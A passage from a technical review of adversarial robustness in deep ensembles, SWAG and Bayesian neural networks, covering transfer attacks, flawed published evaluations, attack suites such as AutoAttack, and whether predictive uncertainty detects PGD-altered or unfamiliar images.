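The comparison is between an average of many networks and a single network, so it doesn't show whether a deep ensemble would have done as well as HMC. The tests on images are weaker evidence than the theorem. Feng and colleagues accept the theorem but found errors in the attacks used in those tests.

Gradients can also vanish for a reason unrelated to averaging. The derivative of the loss with respect to the scores is p − y, the predicted probabilities minus the true label, which is almost zero when a network is nearly certain of the right class. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, counted input gradients shorter than 10⁻⁸ on MNIST. With 15 small networks sampled by HMC, 85.61% of the individual gradients had already vanished before averaging,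 so cancellation can't explain them. After averaging, the share was 85.62%. With a variational method on the same design, averaging raised the share from 61% to 82%. The count would also miss any cancellation that only halved a gradient.

The vanished gradients still made attacks less successful. When Gubri and colleagues used the HMC networks to build attacks on an ordinary network of the same design, with a limit on the total size of the change, only 2.7% succeeded, compared with 44% for attacks built on one ordinary network. The low success rate shows only that an attacker can't learn much from a gradient of zero. Harmful changes may still exist, so the result doesn't establish Bayesian robustness, although it resembles it.

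### One altered input against many networks

Checking whether adversarial inputs transfer between separately trained networks is a more direct test of whether the networks share weaknesses. In practice, inputs made to fool one network often fool another. This should rarely happen if their gradients are unrelated, because a small step of length r along one network's gradient raises the other's loss by about rρg, where ρ is the cosine similarity between the two gradients and g is the norm of the other network's gradient.

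Gubri and colleagues measured this with networks that had the same design and training data but different random starts. They used a version of PGD without random starting points, aimed only at changing the label, with a limit of 4/255 on each pixel. Each of the 50 steps used the gradient of one substitute network. The table gives the share of altered images that then fooled a network the attack had not used:

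| Networks used to build the attack | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, 110-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 77.6% |
| 2 | 74.3% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 92.8% | 94.8% |
| 15 | 98.3% | 97.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the target was trained in the same way as the members of the ensemble under attack, so it is effectively a sixth member, and an attack that fools the other five usually fools it too. One-step attacks transferred less well, at 66% on ImageNet and 55% on CIFAR-10 with five networks.

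These figures count wrong labels, not whether the networks chose the same wrong label or how confident they were, so they show shared weaknesses but not unanimous mistakes. An ensemble might still expose an attacker with only one substitute network. In that setting the attack failed on the ImageNet target 42% of the time, and the ensemble members that weren't fooled would disagree with those that were. An attacker who can train five substitutes removes most of that protection, and a white-box attacker doesn't need transfer.

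Attacks transfer more easily between networks that share a design. In a related ImageNet test, attacks built on one ResNet-50 fooled another ResNet-50 48% of the time, but fooled EfficientNet-B0, which has a quite different design, only 13% of the time. Deep ensembles normally use a single design, which makes the attacker's task easier. Mixing designs should help, but only partly. When Gubri and colleagues attacked one network from each of four designs together, the resulting attacks fooled a fifth design between 50% and 82% of the time.

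### Samples around one solution

SWAG samples probably share more weaknesses than the members of a deep ensemble do. In a deep ensemble, the untrained weights attached to the black pixel are as likely to be positive as negative, so the pixel's effect on the prediction averages to zero over random starts, even in a small network. Those weights never move during a single run, so SWAG records a variance of exactly zero for them and gives them the same values in every network it draws. The samples therefore all react to the pixel in much the same way, which leaves little disagreement to detect and little for averaging to cancel. SWAG can only vary what SGD varied late in training, and SGD tends to move the weights least in directions that the data leave undetermined.

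Measurements of transfer point the same way, though they come from using the samples to attack other networks. Gubri and colleagues reasoned that if an attacker knows a target's design and training data but not its weights, the target is roughly one draw from the posterior. The best attack then minimises the average probability of the true class over S posterior samples:

minimise (1/S) Σₛ p(y | x + δ, θₛ) within the permitted limit

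A defender would use this same averaged prediction to estimate uncertainty, so better posterior samples can help both attacker and defender. The method they favoured adds noise to SGD and repeatedly raises the learning rate to reach new basins. On ImageNet, its samples were about as useful to the attacker as 4.3 separately trained networks, with 40% of the training computation.

Gubri and colleagues also tried SWAG, drawing up to 50 networks. It worked well on both datasets for the computation it required, so the samples aren't just copies of one another. But on CIFAR-10 the benefit of adding samples became noisy after 17, which they attributed to correlation between samples, and on ImageNet SWAG did worse than methods that sample from several basins. *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023) widened the SWAG distribution by adding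 the same extra variance to every weight, drawing from N(w_SWA, Σ_SWAG + βI), and found that using SWAG in its attack improved transfer.

Plain SWA is useful to attackers too. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *LGV*, trained an ordinary ResNet-50 for a few more epochs at a high constant learning rate and recorded its weights four times per epoch. They then attacked ImageNet classifiers that other people had trained, again aiming only at the label:

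| Target | One ordinary network | Average of the recorded weights | All recorded weights in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 | 45.3% | 84.9% | 95.4% |
| VGG-19 | 16.6% | 42.4% | 67.8% |
| Inception v3 | 5.3% | 12.2% | 25.3% |

They explain this partly by flatness. They suggest that the target's loss, as a function of the image, is a slightly shifted version of the substitute's, so an adversarial input on a broad peak of the substitute's loss is likely to have a high loss on the target too. The loss was much flatter around the averaged weights than around the ordinary network's, and the adversarial inputs made from the averaged weights sat on broader peaks. But flatness can't fully explain the result, because the loss was also flatter around the recorded networks than around the ordinary one, yet adversarial inputs made from any one of them transferred less well than those made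 from their average.

Another of their experiments suggests that separate basins are less independent than they seem. They took the deviations of the recorded weights from their average in one run and added them to the average from a second run. As a substitute model, the result did 8.6 percentage points better than random deviations around the same average, and only 7.5 points worse than the second run's own deviations. The directions in which weights vary during one run are evidently informative about networks in other basins.

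All the targets in these tests were ordinary single networks, so the results don't measure how well SWA or SWAG resists an attack. Still, given these results, SWAG's samples seem unlikely to disagree much on an adversarial input. If attacks computed from one run's weights fool networks in other basins, they should fool nearby networks in the same basin even more easily.

### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

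*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, in one important sense, detecting attacked inputs is not much easier than classifying them correctly. An ensemble therefore still has a hard task even if it only has to refuse to answer those inputs.

Call a system that can refuse a detector. An ensemble with an uncertainty threshold is one. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it answers x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either answers correctly or refuses. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never refuses and is robust at ε/2:

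1. Show the possibly altered input x̂ to the detector. If it answers, return that answer.
2. If it refuses, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return its answer to that one.

Suppose x̂ is within ε/2 of the clean image x. The search must succeed, because x itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Any accepted input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and every answer the detector gives within that distance is correct. So the classifier is correct on x̂.

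A similar construction works in reverse, turning a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector refuses any input that has a differently classified neighbour within ε/2, including some clean images.

If an ensemble handles 90% of CIFAR-10 images safely, by answering correctly or refusing, under every change of up to 8/255, then there is a classifier that is right on 90% of them under every change of up to 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. He applied the same check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any then known. For one, the reported figure was 75%, while the best classifier reached 30%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, not ones designed to beat them, and later work had already broken several.

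This argument gives reason to be suspicious of strong detectors, but it doesn't prove they are impossible. The search in step 2 is intractable for a deep network, so a good detector could exist without giving anyone a usable classifier. Tramèr replies that robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. Results for certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically guaranteed, are consistent with his view. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier he cites reached 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. Letting the system refuse inputs roughly doubled the change it could withstand, which is useful but far from a solution.

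The theorem concerns protection against every change within the limit. An ensemble that falls well short of that could still catch many attacks built on a single substitute network.

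## How must an attack on an averaged prediction be computed?

An attack on an ensemble should raise the loss of the averaged prediction, because the ensemble's answer comes from that prediction. Several studies that found averaging robust used attacks with a different objective or lost the gradient through coding errors. When other researchers corrected these attacks, most of the apparent robustness disappeared.

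### The loss of the average

Write pₘ for the probability that member m gives the true class. An attacker could try to raise either of these:

average loss = −(1/M) Σₘ log pₘ

loss of the average = −log((1/M) Σₘ pₘ)

Suppose an attacker changes an image so that the three members of a two-class ensemble give the true class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001. The average of the members' losses is 2.37, but their averaged probability is 0.60, so the loss of the averaged prediction is only 0.51 and the ensemble still classifies the image correctly. Suppose a different change to the same image makes all three members give the true class a probability of 0.4. Both losses are then 0.92, and the ensemble misclassifies the image. An attacker who maximises the average of the members' losses would choose the first change, which makes only one member wrong, while an attacker who maximises the loss of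 the averaged prediction would choose the second, which makes the ensemble wrong.

The two attacks also follow different gradients. The gradient of the loss of the average is a weighted sum of the members' gradients:

∇(−log p̄) = Σₘ (pₘ / Σⱼ pⱼ) · ∇(−log pₘ)

The loss of the average gives most of the weight to members that still favour the true class. In the first case, the third member's weight is 0.0006, compared with 1/3 under the average loss. That member also has the steepest loss, because the slope with respect to its scores is proportional to 1 − pₘ. If all three members' scores are equally sensitive to the image, the third member, which is already wrong, supplies 83% of the total gradient length under the average loss and 0.6% under the loss of the average. *TREND* (2020) calls this problem "gradient domination" and reports that it is worst for weak attacks. Averaging only the signs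 of the members' gradients reduced it.

Feng and colleagues recommend attacking the loss of the averaged prediction whenever the loss is convex, as NLL is. *What's in the box?!* (2021) also found that averaging the members' gradients worked less well than using the gradient of the ensemble's own loss. Two older reports had good results with the average of the members' losses. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) found that attacking this average was more effective than attacking a random member or the member with the highest loss, on an ensemble of four adversarially trained networks. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), it produced better targeted attacks (those that aim for one chosen wrong label) than the loss of the averaged probabilities.

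The result for targeted attacks is not very surprising, because the average loss can't be smaller than the loss of the averaged prediction. A targeted attack lowers the average loss on the wrong label, and lowering it far enough also lowers the loss of the averaged prediction. An untargeted attack raises the average loss on the true label, which doesn't guarantee that the loss of the averaged prediction will rise. An evaluator can run both attacks, as long as they use the averaged prediction to judge whether each has succeeded.

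With more than two classes, even the loss of the average can mislead. If the first class is correct, an averaged prediction of (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) is right with a loss of 0.92, while (0.45, 0.55, 0) is wrong with a loss of 0.80. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. For an ensemble, the margin between the most probable wrong class and the true class avoids the problem:

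margin = maxₖ≠ᵧ p̄ₖ − p̄ᵧ

It is positive exactly when the ensemble is wrong. Attacking each wrong label in turn is another solution.

### Four errors in published attacks

Feng and colleagues examined the code behind several claims that Bayesian networks resist or detect attacks. The networks used HMC, variational inference or dropout, and the original attacks tried only to change the predicted label. None of the methods was a deep ensemble or SWAG, but the errors they found can occur with any method that averages probabilities.

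All the code applied softmax twice. Attack software usually takes raw scores and applies softmax itself, but a Bayesian network outputs probabilities averaged after softmax. With two classes, a second softmax squeezes every probability into the range from 0.27 to 0.73. If the true class has probability 0.01, the second softmax raises it to 0.27 and lowers the loss from 4.61 to 1.30. This distorts the gradient and weakens the attack. Taking the logarithm of the averaged probability p̄ directly avoids the problem. If the software requires scores, the user can supply log p̄, because applying softmax to log p̄ gives p̄.

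The second error was numerical. The networks that Carbone and colleagues used had very large scores. If the true class leads by 200, the other class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction in which to change the image. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100, which would reduce that lead to 2 and restore the gradient without changing any single network's predicted class. They used the rescaled scores to build adversarial images, then tested those images on the original networks. They also attacked the loss of the averaged prediction, whereas the original code had averaged the members' gradients.

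Smith and Gal concluded that model uncertainty could help detect attacks, but their code contained two mistakes. They tested a 50-layer dropout network on clean, noisy and adversarial photographs of cats and dogs. The code processed each of the three groups separately with batch normalisation still in training mode, so the network rescaled each image using statistics from others in its group. A detector could therefore identify which group an image came from. The code also clipped the noisy images from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1, which made them nearly identical and gave them very low model uncertainty.

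After Feng and colleagues fixed these errors, rejecting the most uncertain images no longer raised accuracy on the rest. Accuracy stayed flat or fell as more images were rejected, even under ten-step PGD aimed only at the label, with pixel changes of up to 10/255. Detection was no better than chance, and model uncertainty did no better than total uncertainty.

The fourth error appeared in an evaluation by Zhang and colleagues (2021), who had proposed a training penalty to make variational networks more robust. Their attack computed its gradient from one randomly drawn network instead of the averaged prediction. Its PGD step size was also tens of thousands of times the permitted change, so each step pushed pixels to the edge of that limit and the attack couldn't refine its result. Feng and colleagues cut the step to a tenth of the limit and averaged the predictions of 20 networks.

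The corrections had these effects on accuracy under attack on MNIST:

| Method and limit per pixel | Attack | Original evaluation | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, 0.3 | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| HMC, 0.3 | PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference, 0.3 | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Variational inference, 0.3 | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |
| Variational inference with penalty, 0.16 | PGD | 11.38% | 4.22% |
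| Variational inference with penalty, 0.3 | PGD | 3.64% | 0.04% |

In the original figures for the first two methods, accuracy was higher under PGD than under FGSM, which is a warning sign because PGD should do at least as much damage. The corrections changed several things at once, so the table doesn't show how much of the fall in accuracy came from attacking the loss of the average. Most of it may have come from fixing the numerical errors.

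Bortolussi and colleagues also report a less extreme result on MNIST, with a limit of 0.1. Under 15-step PGD, 86.4% of attacks failed against HMC, 50.8% against variational inference and 33.4% against an ordinary network. They averaged the gradients of 50 networks, so the attack may again have been too weak, but the corrections above don't show how much of this advantage would remain under a stronger one. They found a similar advantage against ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients by querying the model with slightly different inputs. ZOO avoids errors in computing gradients, but its estimate is also zero if rounding makes the model's outputs identical.

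### How a deep ensemble fell from 48% to zero

Correct gradients aren't enough if the attacker stops too early. Tramèr and colleagues tested an ensemble whose training rewarded members for spreading their probabilities over different wrong classes. This is closer to a deep ensemble than the Bayesian networks above, though the members trained together. The original evaluation on CIFAR-10 reported 48% accuracy under attack, with a limit of 0.01 per pixel and ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack in stages, again aiming only at the label:

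| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Adding a different kind of attack | 5% |
| Repeating that attack on the remaining images | 0% |

The attack in the last two rows starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original. PGD starts near the original and moves outwards, so the two attacks can succeed on different images.

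The same researchers broke two other ensembles. One combined three networks of different numerical precision by majority vote. PGD on the networks' averaged probabilities reduced its accuracy to 1.5%, even though the ensemble doesn't average its predictions. The other gave each network a different two-way classification task, and its accuracy fell from a reported 57% to below 5%. Its original evaluation had found nearly 40% accuracy when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.5. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker can then turn every image the same shade of grey, so accuracy well above chance means the original attack missed changes that would have fooled the ensemble.

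### When the weights change at every query

A deep ensemble has a fixed set of members, so a white-box attacker can compute its exact gradient. The same is true of SWAG if the user draws 30 networks once and stores them. If the user instead draws new networks for every query, the attacker must estimate the gradient from other draws.

If an attack uses too few draws per step, its objective shifts from the loss of the average prediction toward the average loss of the individual networks. Suppose SWAG is equally likely to draw any of three networks, which give the true class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001. With one draw per step, the expected loss is 2.37, which is the average loss. With two it is 1.17, and with many it approaches 0.51, the loss of the average prediction. Feng and colleagues used ten draws per step for the attack and 100 to measure the resulting accuracy. They found no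 need for more than ten per step, but SWAG networks may vary by a different amount, so SWAG users should check whether ten is enough.

Randomness can make a defence look much better than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, averaged 20 gradients at each attack step against randomised CIFAR-10 defences. In all nine tests, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and in seven it was lower by more than ten percentage points. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested a defence that averages predictions over random views of each image. The defence gave large gains against transferred attacks, but only a small gain against an attacker who averaged gradients over eight fresh views per step.

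A system that returns the answer of one randomly chosen member needs a different attack from one that averages its members, so evaluators have to know which kind they are testing. For linear classifiers, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) shows that PGD on the expected loss amounts to attacking a single auxiliary classifier that the system doesn't use.

### Standard attack suites

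Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to reduce the number of choices that evaluators can get wrong. It combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls, then continues from the best point so far
- the same method aimed at several wrong labels in turn, with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores
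- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and uses only the model's outputs

The second attack's loss divides the gap between the true class and its main rival by another gap between scores. In its simpler, untargeted form it is

−(zᵧ − maxₖ≠ᵧ zₖ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. Scores of 200, 0 and −200 give the same loss as 2, 0 and −2, so large scores no longer hide the direction of attack. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the first attack left accuracy at 79.7%, while the second cut it to 41.2%. The targeted loss needs at least four classes, so a two-class malware detector requires a different one, such as the margin.

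AutoAttack lowered accuracy below the originally reported figure for 48 of 49 models without random parts, and by more than ten points for 13 of them. Researchers still use it widely. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it on 1,024 validation images at several limits. Newer attack suites lower accuracy somewhat further. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) combined 17 attacks and reduced the accuracy of leading CIFAR-10 defences to at most 0.99 points below AutoAttack's figure.

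A larger problem is testing at only one limit on how much the attack may change the input. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured how accuracy falls as the permitted change grows, and found that rankings of defences depend heavily on the limit. When the limit applied to the overall size of the change, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking as the limit varied. Their combinations of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on most of the 13 held-out defences.

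AutoAttack isn't sufficient for an ensemble with an uncertainty threshold, because it is designed only to change the predicted label. It also needs changes for SWAG with redrawn weights. *AutoAttackFix* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that AutoAttack judges success from a single evaluation, which can be misleading when the output varies. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic suite can replace an attack designed for the particular defence.

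### A protocol for ensembles and SWAG

The following protocol adapts Feng and colleagues' recommendations to deep ensembles and SWAG, with further steps for random weights and thresholds:

1. Set the uncertainty threshold on separate clean data, for instance so that the system accepts 95% of it. Leave it unchanged during testing, and let the attacker know it.
2. For a deep ensemble or a stored set of SWAG networks, use every member at every attack step. If the system redraws its weights, start with ten new draws per step and increase the number until the attack stops improving. Measure the result with about 100 separate draws, grouped as the system would use them, and repeat the evaluation.
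3. Store each SWAG network's batch-normalisation statistics with its weights, and keep them fixed during the attack. Leave on any random parts, such as dropout, that the system uses after deployment.
4. Attack the loss of the average and the margin, and target each wrong label. Use several random starts and enough steps that doubling the number makes no difference.
5. Attack the label and the uncertainty together, so that the wrong answer also passes the threshold.
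6. Run AutoAttack on the averaged prediction, modified if the weights are random, and keep the most damaging result for each image.
7. Count an attack as successful if the system accepts a wrong answer. Report the share of clean inputs it rejects as well, since a system that rejects everything would never fail this test.

Redrawing SWAG weights makes the third step slow. An attack with 40 iterations and ten draws per iteration needs 400 networks, each of which needs its own pass over training data to compute its batch normalization statistics. The evaluator can save time by preparing a large pool of networks in advance and drawing from it, and keeping a separate pool for the final measurement.

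In the fifth step, the attacker should lower the entropy of the averaged prediction, not the average entropy of the members. If members are certain of opposite answers, each has low entropy but their average has high entropy, so the system would reject the input. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) already tests attacks on uncertainty as well as labels, using PGD against the label, an attack that raises entropy, and Feng and colleagues' combined attack on both.

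If the system still seems robust, the evaluator should raise the perturbation limit until accuracy collapses. If accuracy doesn't collapse, the attack is probably faulty, and the evaluator should check the gradients first. For SWAG, the evaluator can also attack the single SWA network at the centre of the distribution and check whether the averaged prediction misclassifies the resulting images. If it does so where the direct attack failed, the direct attack was too weak.

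## Does uncertainty rise when an attack aims only at the label?

Uncertainty usually rises when an attack takes one large step, as FGSM does. When an attack takes many small steps, as PGD does, uncertainty often falls below its level on clean images, even though the attacker only tried to change the label. Most of the evidence comes from Bayesian methods related to deep ensembles and SWAG, because few researchers have attacked those two directly and measured their uncertainty.

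### Direct tests of ensembles and SWAG

The most useful test would run PGD against an ensemble's averaged prediction and report how well the ensemble's uncertainty separates attacked images from clean ones. Schweighofer and colleagues ran a similar test, using deep ensembles to compare how well different measures of uncertainty detect FGSM and PGD images. But their attack targeted only one member, so the images weren't designed to fool the others. They don't claim robustness and say they used the attacks only to study how the measures behave.

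*Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) attacked a whole ensemble whose members had been trained to classify ordinary images correctly and to disagree on images unlike the training data. Under white-box FGSM, the ensemble flagged 99.8% of attacked images on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. That figure is optimistic, because the researchers had used the same attack to choose between versions of the ensemble. The ensemble also flagged 39.2% of CIFAR-10 images with harmless random noise added, compared with 4.6% of clean ones. Ordinary deep ensembles aren't trained to disagree in this way, so we can infer little about them from these results.

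Tests of SWAG under attack are scarcer still. Penrod, Termotto and colleagues (2022), in *Success of Uncertainty-Aware Deep Models Depends on Data Manifold Geometry*, compared it with a deep ensemble and four other methods on MNIST digits. The attack was black-box and aimed only at the label. For each target, they trained an ordinary network to copy the target's answers, ran PGD on the copy, and showed the resulting images to the target. They limited the overall size of the change, which is the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes, instead of the change to each pixel. Four of the results were:

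| Method | Accuracy under attack | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 90.4% | 3.3 |
| Bayesian network | 90.2% | 2.7 |
| Deep ensemble, 30 networks | 85.9% | 10.9 |
| SWAG, 30 samples | 37.8% | 12.4 |

The sizes differ because Penrod and colleagues tuned each attack until it fooled the copy to about the same degree. Dropout and the Bayesian network were therefore tested much less severely than the other two. The comparison between the ensemble and SWAG is fairer, and the ensemble did far better, although SWAG's images were changed about 14% more. This fits the expectation that samples from around one solution share more weaknesses than separately trained networks do. The changes to both sets of images were very large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a size of 10.9 over 784 pixels is a typical change of 0.39 per pixel, which is more than the cap of 0.3 that most MNIST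 attacks use.

The ensemble may have scored 85.9% only because the copy was a poor substitute for 30 networks. Penrod and colleagues didn't run a white-box attack, which would settle this. On a second dataset, with only two input values per example, the ensemble and SWAG both scored 39.6%, which is below chance for two classes.

Penrod and colleagues also conclude that uncertainty can generally detect attacks on image-like data, but they give no detection scores for the attacked digits. They argue largely from a toy dataset whose points lie along a line in a plane. When they moved points away from the line, the ensemble's members disagreed because their decision boundaries differed there. When they moved points along the line, every method was about equally vulnerable. They set the size of these moves but did not choose directions to fool a model, so the experiment supports the idea that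 members disagree away from the data but does not test whether this holds against an attacker.

*Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) measured the accuracy of SWAG and several other Bayesian methods on MNIST and FashionMNIST. On FashionMNIST, PGD was the most effective attack against every method except HMC, where a gradient-free genetic algorithm did up to 30% better than PGD. Attackers therefore seem able to use SWAG's gradients. None of these studies shows whether SWAG's uncertainty rises or falls under attack, and none tested plain SWA or MultiSWAG.

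### Early results with FGSM

The claim that uncertainty rises under attack goes back to early work on Bayesian networks. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, trained four kinds of Bayesian network on MNIST: dropout, two variational methods, and probabilistic backpropagation, which updates a normal distribution over each weight as training examples arrive. They attacked each network with white-box FGSM aimed at the label, correctly using the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss.

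Rawat and colleagues tracked total uncertainty, model uncertainty and the variation ratio, which is the share of sampled networks that don't choose the most common label. If 70 of 100 sampled networks call a digit a 3, the variation ratio is 0.3. As the attack grew stronger, accuracy fell quickly and all three measures rose well above their values on clean digits. They concluded that Bayesian neural networks could be used to detect adversarial inputs.

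These measurements may well be right, but they cover one weak attack on one easy dataset, as Feng and colleagues point out. Adding random noise to the digits also raised uncertainty in much the same way. Noise reduced accuracy far more gradually than the attack did, so a threshold strict enough to reject attacked digits would probably also reject many noisy digits that the network had classified correctly.

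The number of steps matters because the attack can keep raising the loss after the label changes. With two classes, the label changes once the probability of the true class falls below 0.5, where the loss is 0.69. Further steps might raise the loss to 4.61, where the true class has a probability of 0.01 and the entropy is only 0.056 nats, so an attacker who wanted only an error gets a confident one. If that prediction is the average of five members, none of them can give the true class a probability above 0.05, so all five agree on the wrong label. With ten classes, the members could still predict different wrong labels, so low entropy isn't guaranteed.

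FGSM often stops before the members confidently agree on a wrong label. It takes a single step, and by the end of that step the initial gradient may no longer point towards higher loss, and the members may not strongly agree on any label for the image. PGD takes several steps, so it can keep correcting its direction until the members confidently predict a wrong label.

### Four Bayesian methods under PGD

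In 2024, Feng and colleagues ran the test that the early work lacked, using HMC, dropout and two forms of variational inference. The older form fits a separate normal distribution to each weight. The newer one, function-space variational inference, is designed around the functions the network computes instead of its individual weights. Feng and colleagues considered it the best approximate method for uncertainty at the time.

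The attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on FashionMNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They were white-box attacks that used the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction, and PGD took 40 steps. The final predictions were averaged over 100 networks. HMC is so slow that it could be used only with a four-layer network of about 100,000 weights, and only on MNIST and FashionMNIST. The CIFAR-10 tests used 18-layer networks.

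Averaging did not stop the attack from changing the predicted labels. On CIFAR-10, PGD cut the accuracy of the three methods to between 4.2% and 5.3%, compared with 4.7% for an ordinary network and 10% for random guessing. HMC's accuracy fell to 0.6% on MNIST and 6.7% on FashionMNIST.

To test detection, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and rejected those with the highest total uncertainty. They measured accuracy on the accepted images as the share rejected rose from 0% to 99%, then averaged those accuracies. Suppose there are 100 clean images, all classified correctly, and 100 attacked ones, all misclassified. Accuracy starts at 50%. If the system rejects 50 attacked images, 100 of the remaining 150 answers are right, or 67%. If it rejects 50 clean ones instead, only 50 of the 150 are right, or 33%.

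Feng and colleagues put the average at 87.5 for a perfect detector, 50 for a random one and 12.5 for one that rejects every clean image before any attacked one. The highest and lowest figures are based on accuracy changing linearly as more images are rejected. But when a perfect detector rejects a fraction r of the images, accuracy is 0.5/(1 − r) until r reaches one half, which gives an average of 84.7. The same calculation gives 15.3 for a detector that rejects all the clean images first, so several scores that look slightly better than the worst possible are actually the worst possible.

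| Data | Method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| MNIST | Dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| MNIST | Variational, weights | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| MNIST | Variational, functions | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| FashionMNIST | Dropout | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| FashionMNIST | Variational, weights | 62.0 | 30.7 | 24.9 |
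| FashionMNIST | Variational, functions | 69.6 | 30.9 | 24.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational, weights | 82.4 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational, functions | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

PGD targeted only the label, yet it made detection much worse than chance for every method except HMC. On CIFAR-10, the scores of about 20 to 23 mean the systems mostly rejected clean images and accepted attacked ones. Tightening the threshold to be safer would have increased the share of wrong answers.

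FGSM gave the opposite result, in line with Rawat and colleagues. Its scores are inflated because many FGSM images were still classified correctly. With function-space variational inference on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 93.5% on clean images and 43.9% under FGSM, so rejecting images at random would score about 69, not 50. The actual score was 85.2, still well above chance, and the same comparison puts all eleven FGSM scores above chance. Testing only FGSM would therefore have suggested that the detector works.

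### Adding the uncertainty to the target

PGD+ is the stronger attack that Feng and colleagues designed for systems with a rejection threshold. It has two stages:

1. Run 40 steps of PGD against the model's own predicted label, so the attacker doesn't need to know the true one.
2. Starting from the result, run 40 more steps that lower total uncertainty, while staying within the limit around the original image.

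The order matters because lowering entropy usually raises the probability of whichever class is already ahead. If the first stage leaves a two-class prediction at 0.3 for the true class and 0.7 for the wrong one, reducing the entropy then pushes the wrong class's probability towards 1. Starting with the second stage would make the model more confident in the right answer. Feng and colleagues found the two-stage attack stronger than 80 steps against either the label alone or a weighted sum of the two objectives.

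The gradients of one dropout network became small during the attack. A variant that first attacked the same network with dropout switched off cut accuracy to 2% and defeated the detector. An attacker could do the same to SWAG by first attacking the single SWA network at its centre.

PGD+ lowered nine of the eleven scores, often only slightly because PGD had already caused most of the drop. Function-space variational inference on MNIST fell the most, from 38.8 to 17.5. Dropout's score on MNIST rose slightly, so an evaluator should run both attacks and keep the more damaging result for each image.

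HMC was the exception on MNIST, where it scored 63.2 under PGD, above chance, and 60.2 when the attack also targeted uncertainty. Its mistakes were also less confident. Averaged over the rejection levels, its accepted predictions had an NLL of 4.1 under PGD, compared with 7.5 to 10.4 for the other three methods. On FashionMNIST, however, HMC fell to 47.7 under PGD, about the level of random rejection, and to 41.3 under PGD+. Averaging over a carefully sampled posterior seems to help uncertainty flag some errors under attack, but not reliably, and the evidence comes from one small network design.

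All these attacks used the full standard limits, which are large enough to defeat ordinary networks completely. With a smaller limit, PGD may be able to change the label but not make the network confident in the wrong answer. Detection could then work better, and Feng and colleagues suggest studying this.

### Disguising unfamiliar objects

Many systems use uncertainty to reject objects that belong to none of their classes. Feng and colleagues tested this use by mixing equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images. The unfamiliar images were clothing for the digit classifiers, digits for the clothing classifiers, and house numbers for the CIFAR-10 classifiers. Any answer to an unfamiliar image is wrong, so there is no correct label to attack. They altered only the unfamiliar images, within the same pixel limits as before, to lower the model's total uncertainty.

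Before the attack, the scores ranged from 75 to 84, close to the maximum. Under PGD, all three methods scored between 15.2 and 15.3 on CIFAR-10, the minimum of the scale. The classifiers became more certain about nearly every altered house number than about real CIFAR-10 images. The same three methods scored between 15 and 21 on the other two datasets. HMC again did better, scoring 47.2 for the digit classifier and 45.1 for the clothing classifier, both slightly below the score for random rejection.

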